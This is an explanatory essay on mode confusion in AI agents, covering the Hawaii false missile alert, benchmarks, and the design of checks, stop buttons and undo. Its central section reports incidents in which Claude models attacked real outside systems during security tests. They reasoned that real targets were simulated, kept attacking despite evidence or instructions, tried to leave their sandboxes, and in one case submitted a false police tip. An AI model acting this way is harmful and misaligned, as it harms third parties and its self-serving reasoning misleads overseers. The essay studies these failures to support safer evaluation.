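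Confusing an exercise with real work is probably the most dangerous mode error an agent can make. In most of the earlier examples, the agent could have asked what the user wanted. Here the user's wishes may be clear, and the agent may instead be unsure where a connection leads or whether an account belongs to anyone. An agent that believes it is in an exercise also loses its usual reason for caution, because it thinks its actions can't hurt anybody. It could do damage while following every instruction, unlike Replit's agent, which violated a freeze when it deleted a live database.

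### The Hawaii missile alert

People confuse exercises with reality too. On January 13, 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The supervisor phoned the officers coming on duty, pretended to be from the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. According to the first account by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reproduced in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018), the recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but included the words "This is not a drill" in between.

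One officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and sent everyone in Hawaii a real alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. The alert included an instruction to seek shelter immediately and a statement that this was not a drill. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce publicly that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

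The FCC found that the officer had mistaken the drill for an emergency, MPR News (2018) reported, so the alert was not simply a wrong click in a menu. This fits Norman's description of a mode error, because sending the alert would have been right if a missile had been coming. At first, the FCC had only a written statement and could not fully judge whether the officer had believed the threat was real, though it noted that the officer had correctly remembered the misleading words. Its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, states that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real".

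The software had prompted the officer to confirm the alert, but the prompt was the same for tests and real alerts, so someone who thought a missile was coming would answer yes. The agency also did not require a second officer to agree. Afterwards it had two officers validate every alert and test, required that supervisors be told about drills in advance, and prepared a correction message for any future false alarm. It also asked its software supplier to separate the test and live systems more clearly, and suspended missile drills until it had finished its own investigation.

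### Real systems in a simulated exercise

AI models have since made the opposite mistake. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems.

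The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. The prompt was therefore wrong about the model's situation, like the Claude Code prompt that described an attentive user as absent. Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

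The three models reached different conclusions about the systems they found:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but must be part of the exercise. | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | This might be the real internet, but was more likely a simulation. | Continued |
| An internal research model (one run) | The internet was a replica; much later, the target was a real company. | Stopped attacking that company |

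Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside machines. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign that someone had staged the systems.

Anthropic first explained all this largely as mode confusion. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It had also discovered that an early version of Claude Opus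 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January 2026.

### Was the model confused?

Mythos 5 may have honestly believed the target was simulated because it trusted the prompt and misjudged the evidence. In that case, it would have stopped if it had known the truth. Alternatively, its reasoning may have been biased toward the assigned goal, and it kept concluding that the target was simulated because that conclusion let it continue. The model would write "this is a simulation" in either case, so its statements can't show which explanation is right. A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

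The false prompt does make honest confusion plausible. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and each sign that it is on the real internet is twice as likely to appear there as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even. But the signs aren't independent, because a simulation good enough to produce the first would probably produce the others too. An honest model could therefore keep its belief for quite a while, but it should not become more confident as the signs accumulate.

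After an incident in which Mythos 5 published software, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to its plan, but in nearly 0% by the time it published the software. Anthropic also showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The fresh copies had not seen the prompt's false claim, which would explain some of this gap but probably not all of it.

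The altered transcripts are stronger evidence. Anthropic replayed transcripts from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added signs. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". If believing in the simulation had allowed the model to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

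When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt on this point as permission to go ahead.

Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions suggest the same. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less.

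None of this shows that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for examining the model's internal activity picked up signs of doubt that were missing from its written reasoning, but Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

Some of the bias may also be carryover, in which the model continues what it has been doing. Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the message. This drop could occur even if the goal had no special influence on the model.

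### The other two models

In the original transcript, the internal research model stopped after recognizing a real company. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases, so the good outcome may have been lucky. The model was also biased in reading the evidence, though less than Mythos 5. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real while investigating the question, while a fresh copy that judged each piece separately labelled 66% as real.

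However, this model gave up much more readily. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken exercise without penalty, the model ended the exercise every time within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. When questioned, it also conceded that its reasoning had been at least partly biased.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to honest confusion, but it was confused about whether it had permission, not about whether the company was real. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorized to access the company's system. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. It was still careless, questioning who owned the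 system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

### An independent investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so a false claim that the agent had no internet access can't explain its actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not initially know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

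Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, investigated this by editing the summary from which the model resumed its work. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person it was about to attack was real and unrelated to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. Even when the summary also included an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

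If a model gives the right answer and then does the opposite, it is not confused in the ordinary sense. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking an agent whether an action is safe is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found clearly invalid arguments in Mythos 5's reasoning, all of which supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the owner of a software project must be an AI agent, though human programmers keep such files too. Honest mistakes would probably have supported the opposite conclusion at least occasionally.

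The evidence favours biased reasoning as the explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. The false prompt may well have started Anthropic's incident, but it doesn't explain why the model kept going when the evidence changed. The cause of this bias is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably a drive to complete tasks, but they lacked the details of the model's training needed to confirm this.

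### Older and newer models

Anthropic then tested eight of its models in two simulated scenarios. One recreated a security exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. The other used ordinary coding and data work that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
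|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But in the security exercise they did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so these figures don't support Anthropic's early hope that more advanced models behave better. The second column is more encouraging, and probably more relevant to coding agents.

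The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the software running the scenarios was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the security exercise, the newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues had a related problem with their own simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so they may only have been better at recognizing the test.

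Training may encourage models to assume that they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" when unsure will usually have been right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. This rate was higher than in most other recent models, but it fell during training, so training was not obviously rewarding the habit.

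### A false tip to the police

Other unintended actions have happened outside security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on an outside server, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the security incidents and their real-world impact minimal.

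According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip that it might have seen "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

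Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

Little is known about what the model believed. It may have taken the page for practice material, an understandable mistake since its job was to perform "example tasks". It may have known the form was real and thought that submitting it was allowed, much as Opus 4.7 thought about the company. Or it may never have considered who would read the tip. The tip is consistent with all three, and nobody has published experiments on this case like those on Mythos 5. The present evidence doesn't justify calling it either confusion or biased reasoning.

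### Marking, isolating and doubting

Designers can try to mark exercises reliably, isolate them from the real world, and train agents to be careful when in doubt, but each approach has a drawback.

Labeling a task as an exercise works only if the label is accurate. The Hawaii recording contradicted itself, and Anthropic's prompt was wrong about internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. Anthropic also wants every prompt to specify which systems and actions are in scope.

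A harness could label a task "exercise" only after confirming that the agent can't reach the outside world, and remove the label if that changed. This takes more work than writing a sentence in a prompt, and the check has to cover every route out. A clear label can also spoil a test, since a model may behave differently when it knows it is in an exercise. But if a sentence in the prompt were enough to establish an exercise, anyone could write "this is only a simulation" to get an agent to do something harmful.

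Isolating the test environment protects people even if the mark showing whether a task is an exercise is wrong or the model ignores it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic now wants cybersecurity tests to run without internet access by default, and wants testers to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target tend to look for others.

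These changes delayed work at Anthropic, which paused outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Testers can't see how a model would behave on the open internet if it has no access to it, and an exercise built around live websites may not work at all. Even a sealed environment can have an unknown flaw, as OpenAI discovered.

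The remaining option is for agents that are unsure whether a system is real to assume it is before doing anything that would harm a real one. Even a small chance that the system is real can be reason enough to stop. Suppose finishing an exercise is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and attacking a real system by mistake is worth −100. The agent should continue only if the chance that the system is real is below about 1%. If the mistake is worth −1,000, the limit is about 0.1%. Mythos 5's first estimate of 5% was too high for it to continue under either limit, and so was 2%.

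The rule to treat a doubtful situation as real has to apply to the consequences of one's actions. The officer in Hawaii treated a doubtful situation as real by believing the alarm, and that caused the false alert. If the officer had instead assumed that the alert would have real consequences, that would have been a reason to check with a colleague first, though with a missile possibly minutes away, even a short check could have delayed a needed warning.

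For AI agents, the main drawback of caution is that they may not act when they should. A cautious agent may refuse a legitimate security exercise, so that testers underestimate what it can do, or ask a developer for permission to clear an obviously disposable database. Anthropic faced this tradeoff when it trained Mythos 5. Some early training tasks rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, but Anthropic feared they were making it lazy. It trained one version with those tasks and one without, and released the one without, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of the laziness.

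The agent can limit its caution to actions that could hurt someone, since reading a public page or searching a local folder is usually harmless whether or not the surroundings are real. A monitor can apply the same rule if it doesn't rely on the agent's account of the situation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning.

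A cautious agent also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its exercise, recognized that it could no longer succeed, and tried to end the task. The command for ending it failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a real system. A working command would probably have prevented the incident.

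## Testing for mode confusion and recovering from it

A designer can list an agent's modes, label them and enforce the dangerous ones without knowing whether users will keep track of them or whether the agent will read requests correctly. An experiment that Sarter and Woods ran with airline pilots in the early 1990s is a good model for testing both. Sarter and Woods first decided which misunderstandings to look for, then designed a flight that would expose each one.

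### The pilot experiment

Sarter and Woods chose what to test based on an earlier survey and observations of pilots in training. They then had twenty pilots each fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen had considerable airline experience on that aircraft, and six were about to finish training on it. An instructor sat in the other seat and played air traffic control, while an observer behind them introduced failures and took notes.

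Some probes were events, such as the instructor pulling on the control yoke during a climb. This put the autopilot into a different mode, and the pilot had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. Other probes were questions, such as asking pilots to predict which mode codes would appear when the aircraft was about to level off.

Fewer than six of the 20 had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when the situation was unusual or they had to predict what the automation would do:

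| Probe | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 80% |
| Predict the two main mode codes during the takeoff roll | 75% |
| Say at what altitude the go-around mode becomes available | 75% |
| Name any way to leave the automatic approach mode | 35% |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in two kinds of automatic descent | 55% and 60% |
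| Explain what happens if the glideslope signal fails above and below 1,500 feet | 46% and 85% |

The problem extends beyond the 35% who could name no way out of the approach mode, because another 35% named some methods that work and some that don't. A pilot who has to turn immediately to avoid another aircraft has no time to try the wrong ones.

In the takeoff question, most pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake. But below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left that step out. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect it, three of them immediately realized their mistake. One of the four who had answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise. A tester should therefore watch what people do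 before asking about it, since the question can reveal the answer. The tester should then ask for their reasons, because people can act correctly without understanding why the action is needed.

### Why asking people isn't enough

Earlier surveys had asked pilots whether they still didn't understand some of the system's modes and features. The simulator revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than the survey answers had suggested, particularly among experienced pilots. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

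Sarter and Woods give two plausible reasons for this overconfidence. Pilots can get by for years with a few familiar methods, and they rarely face situations that would expose the gaps in their knowledge. A survey can find only the gaps that people know they have.

Users of AI agents can also be satisfied without understanding what the agent is doing. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent plan holidays, make slides and budget a stipend with Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person attempted two tasks while thinking aloud, and their average usability ratings were mostly between "good" and "excellent".

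The recordings, however, showed that 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many users didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Operator generally froze without an error message, and users blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves.

Some of the misunderstandings were about the kind of task under way. Several participants typed only the first step, intending to give the others later, and the agent treated it as the whole job. When Operator asked a participant to "Take Over" to sign in to a slide program, the participant thought it wanted them to make the slides and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Shome and colleagues didn't count how often these misunderstandings happened, so the study doesn't give a rate of mode confusion. It does show that high ratings are poor evidence that users know what an agent is doing.

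### Four tests for an agent

The first test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the intended mode. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in a single feature, such as whether the agent can undo the action. In 12 of the pairs, that feature is what the user requested. In one of these, an agent is about to move a meeting in the user's calendar, and the two versions differ only in the request. In the first version, the user has written "Move Project Sync to 3 PM", and in the second, the user has asked the agent to review the calendar for conflicts and report what it finds.

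Some test pairs for a coding agent could end with the same sentence. "Can you fix this?" could follow a crash in the user's own code or in another company's software. The agent should score a point only if it gets both halves right, so that an agent that always edits or never edits scores zero.

Scoring each prompt separately can be badly misleading. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed within only nine of the 48 prompt pairs, so it missed most of the differences that mattered.

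Testers also have to decide which answer is right, and people disagree. The benchmark's three annotators voted for acting 81% of the time when the user had requested the action and 53% of the time when the user had asked for something narrower. The models treated the request as a much firmer limit, acting 78 to 100 percentage points less often in the second case. With real users, testers can avoid some of this disagreement by asking them what they want before showing them what the agent does. Users who don't know should form a separate group, for whom a clarifying question is probably the right response.

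The second test switches modes partway through a conversation. The user requests several edits and then asks a question, or discusses a function for a while and then writes "Rename it". The tester compares each conversation with one that has the same length and final message but no switch. If an agent edits the file after "Why is this slow?" in 20% of conversations that began with edits and 5% of those that began with questions, the difference may be carryover from the earlier mode. But earlier requests for edits can also be evidence that the user wants another, so the tester should use final messages that people interpret the same way after either history.

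A third test states a restriction once and checks later whether the agent still follows it. The user says "Don't change anything" in the first message, then complains about an ugly loop after five, 20 or 50 more messages. Some runs place the complaint after the harness has summarized the conversation. In a second version, the user repeats the restriction just before the complaint. An agent that leaves the code alone only in that version has probably lost track of the original restriction. In a third version, the user lifts the restriction and requests an edit, which catches an agent that passes the other two by never editing.

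The fourth test checks what the user believes. The tester pauses the session, covers the screen and asks what the agent is doing, whether the next message could change a file, and what would make the agent start editing. The tester then compares the answers with the harness's record. The tester can also repeat the trick with the control yoke by changing the mode during the session, as a crash or an update might, and seeing whether the user notices before typing the next instruction. The tester should do this on a copy of the project.

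### Making the tests realistic

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Lim and Neo reduced this problem by continuing real coding sessions instead of inventing them. They had a language model guess which of two transcripts was more realistic, comparing each with a set of real sessions. It chose their continuations 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and scenarios that an AI had built from scratch 29%.

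Prompts that state what the user has consented to can make the test too easy. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorized actions from zero to 17.1%. A good set of tests therefore includes prompts with and without the statement, with results reported separately for each.

The tester has to run the whole product, because the agent's behavior depends on the harness as well as the model. In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one agent product and 27.7% in another. The product with the lowest rates asks before continuing.

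Tests for mode confusion need to let the agent act, because what it says it would do may not match what it does. Pochampally had models judge whether a proposed action needed the user's approval, then gave them the same situations as tasks with simulated tools. All ten models asked the user less often when they had to do the task themselves, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate falling from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the reason for the drop isn't clear, but a developer who relied on the 47.5% figure would expect far more questions than users would get.

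The record of what the agent did should therefore come from the files and the tool calls. Command-line logs alone miss the edits that many agents make through a built-in tool. It also helps to run the tests on two trivial programs, one that always edits and one that never does. If either scores well, the tests need more work.

### Why one error rate isn't enough

Suppose that an agent edits files in response to 12 of 100 test questions, and only talks in response to 9 of 100 test requests for edits. These numbers are invented. A developer wants to know what will happen over 1,000 turns, and the answer depends on what users ask for:

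| | 800 requests, 200 questions | 200 requests, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions | 24 | 96 |
| Withheld actions | 72 | 18 |
| All errors | 96 | 114 |
| Share of edits that nobody requested | 3% (24 of 752) | 35% (96 of 278) |

The agent is the same in both columns. In the first, 97% of its edits are wanted, but only because most users are asking for edits. A user who asks a question still has a 12% chance of getting an unwanted edit. The first column may be closer to ordinary coding, since 18.2% of the prompts that Baumann and colleagues collected were requests to understand code. A team that mainly uses the agent to understand an old project would be closer to the second.

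The total number of errors is also a poor guide because the two kinds of error waste different amounts of time. Suppose an unrequested action takes 20 minutes to find and reverse, while a withheld action takes one minute to correct with another message. In the first column, unrequested actions waste 480 minutes and withheld ones waste 72, for a total of 552.

Suppose a more hesitant agent edits on only 2 of 100 questions but replies without acting on 15 of 100 requests. Over the same 1,000 turns, it makes 4 unrequested edits and withholds 120 requested ones. That is 124 errors instead of 96, but they waste only 200 minutes. Ranking the two agents by accuracy would put the worse one first, at least for users who lose this much time to each kind of error. Someone who leaves the agent running overnight might prefer the first agent, because a withheld action could waste the whole night.

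An average can also hide rare, severe failures, so a report should describe any severe cases individually. A hundred runs are too few to estimate reliably how often they occur. Even if the agent deletes nothing important in any of those runs, the true rate of such deletions could plausibly be as high as 3%. The 12% in the example is uncertain too, with a plausible range of roughly 7% to 20%.

A prompt that reduces unnecessary edits can also stop agents from making necessary ones. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed, and they made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Explicitly allowing them to leave the code alone reduced these edits. But when given the same prompt and some code that was still broken, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 made edits in only 18.7% of cases, and those using GPT-5.4 mini in 6.4%. A test that used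 only repaired code would have shown a clear improvement and missed this problem.

Models also differ in whether they tend to act when they should hold back or hold back when they should act. In Pochampally's judgment test, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where the annotators would have held back, compared with 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini held back in 29% of the cases where the annotators would have acted, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

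### What incident records and benchmarks leave out

No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to measure mode confusion directly. Lim and Neo's questions-only test comes closest to measuring unrequested actions, but it has no matching requests, so an agent that never edited would get a perfect score. Pochampally measures both kinds of error, but in short scenarios where the mode doesn't change partway through. None of the benchmarks described here measures what real users think the agent is doing.

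Records of real incidents can partly fill the gap. Wang and colleagues, whose collection includes the Replit deletion, began with 3,754 entries in two public databases. They searched these for products that act on a user's behalf, checked 950 candidates against the original news reports, and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. From these they developed 12 categories of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one.

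The largest category, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. OpenAI's Operator clearly mistook a question for an order when it bought eggs that the user had asked it only to find. But the category also includes a case in which an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when asked to make a headshot look more professional. This wasn't mode confusion, because editing the picture was the right kind of task.

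Another 88 incidents come under "unclear agent role", which mostly concerns people who didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or what authority it had. Cursor's support agent, for instance, answered customers as "Sam" and invented a company policy that they took to be official. So neither figure is a count of mode confusion.

The databases also omit the details needed to produce such a count. According to Wang and colleagues, the databases don't record how independently the agent was working, how many actions it had taken since the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. To identify mode confusion, an investigator would also need the user's exact words, the mode setting and what the user thought was happening.

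Dramatic failures are also overrepresented in public records. People are unlikely to report to an incident database that an agent explained how to rename a variable instead of renaming it, so the records probably include almost no cases where an agent failed to act when the user wanted it to. A company's own logs would be a better source, especially if the product had buttons marked "I didn't ask for this" and "I wanted you to do it".

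### Deciding when the user should check

Tests will never remove every mistake, so users also need to recover from any that remain. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as travel planning and image editing. The participants usually went through the same four stages: they checked whether the final result looked right, diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work.

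Most agents in use at the time asked for confirmation only at the end, if at all. Seven of the eight participants disliked this, but checking every step would be tedious. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task without an error only 35% of the time, so the timing of the checks matters.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the best timing from the four stages. For each point at which the agent could next stop, they add up:

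*expected time = time to check + (chance that all steps so far are right × expected time for the rest) + the sum, over each step that could be the first wrong one, of (its chance × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + expected time for the rest))*

A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of stopping points with the lowest total. The recommended checks are more frequent when the agent is unreliable or slow to redo its work, and less frequent when each check takes the user a long time.

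In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Most of the tasks included a planted error. With the model's checks, the average task took 229 seconds instead of 265, a 13.54% reduction. People spent more time confirming in total, though each check was 38% quicker because it covered fewer steps. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check only at the end.

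Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Misreading a question as a request is about as early as an error can be, so one check just before an agent's first edit could prevent all the work that would follow from the misreading.

A check for mode confusion has to ask about the kind of task. A user who reviews an unwanted edit step by step may find nothing wrong, since the new code can be correct and the tests can pass. Asking "You asked why this function is slow. Should I also change it?" exposes the mistake, while asking "Does this step look right?" may not.

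The model also measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo anything it gets wrong. If the agent sends an email to the wrong person, checking it afterwards is too late, however efficient the schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. For these actions, the expected harm from an unwanted change is a better guide than the average time saved.

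### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A user who notices a mistake while the agent is working needs a way to interrupt it. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study asked for pause and stop buttons. Manus accepted new messages while it was working, but some people hesitated to send one because they worried it might derail the task.

Messages are an unreliable way to stop an agent. An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a user's email after she ordered it to stop, and more than 200 emails were gone by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. A stop button should therefore send its command to the harness, which can block all further tool calls whatever the model outputs. A tester can press the button at random moments and count the changes the agent makes afterwards.

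Stopping an agent mid-task can leave the work broken. If it halts halfway through renaming a function in 40 files, the project won't run. The harness should then list the changed files and let the user choose between finishing the job and restoring the originals.

Restoring the edited files is easiest if the harness saves a copy of the project before the agent's first edit. But if a colleague has since changed one of the same files, restoring the old copy would delete the colleague's work too. The harness should therefore reverse only the agent's changes and ask the user about any that overlap with the colleague's. It also has to tell the model that it reversed the changes. Otherwise the agent may assume that its edit is still there, or notice that it is missing and make it again.

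An agent that discovers it has misread a request shouldn't immediately undo everything, because that might be another unrequested action. The programmer with the slow function may be annoyed about the edit but still want to keep the faster code. The agent should first stop and report something like, "I took your question as a request to change the function. I edited orders.py and ran the tests, which added 12 rows to the shared test database. I can restore the file, but I can't safely remove the rows. The function was slow because it sent a separate query for every order."

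This reply tells the user how the misunderstanding arose, what the agent changed, and what would remain after undoing the changes. The list of changes should come from the harness's own record. The reply also answers the user's original question, which apologizing and restoring the file would not do. The user can correct the agent's reading of the request as well as its edits, so the agent is less likely to repeat the mistake with the next question.

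### When a correction comes too late

People often misunderstand each other, but they usually recover within a sentence or two. Conversation researchers call this repair. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, speakers prefer to let the person who caused the trouble correct it. If an agent answers the wrong question, the user can say "No, I meant the other function" and get a better answer.

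This works much less well for actions. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing the cache of a single project. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The agent could understand a correction and still be unable to restore most of the files.

Sometimes the agent harms someone outside the conversation, and apologizing to the user doesn't repair that harm. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system when it removed another member from a waiting list. Its user asked it to reverse this, but it could not restore the member's place.

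Designers can avoid some of these cases by giving the agent a reversible version of the action. The agent can move files to the trash instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft. The harness can also hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, so that a user who only wanted to discuss the wording has time to object. This delay does little harm for an ordinary email, but it would be unacceptable for an urgent warning. For actions with no reversible version, such as giving up a place on a waiting list run by someone else, the agent has to interpret the request correctly before acting, which usually means asking the user.
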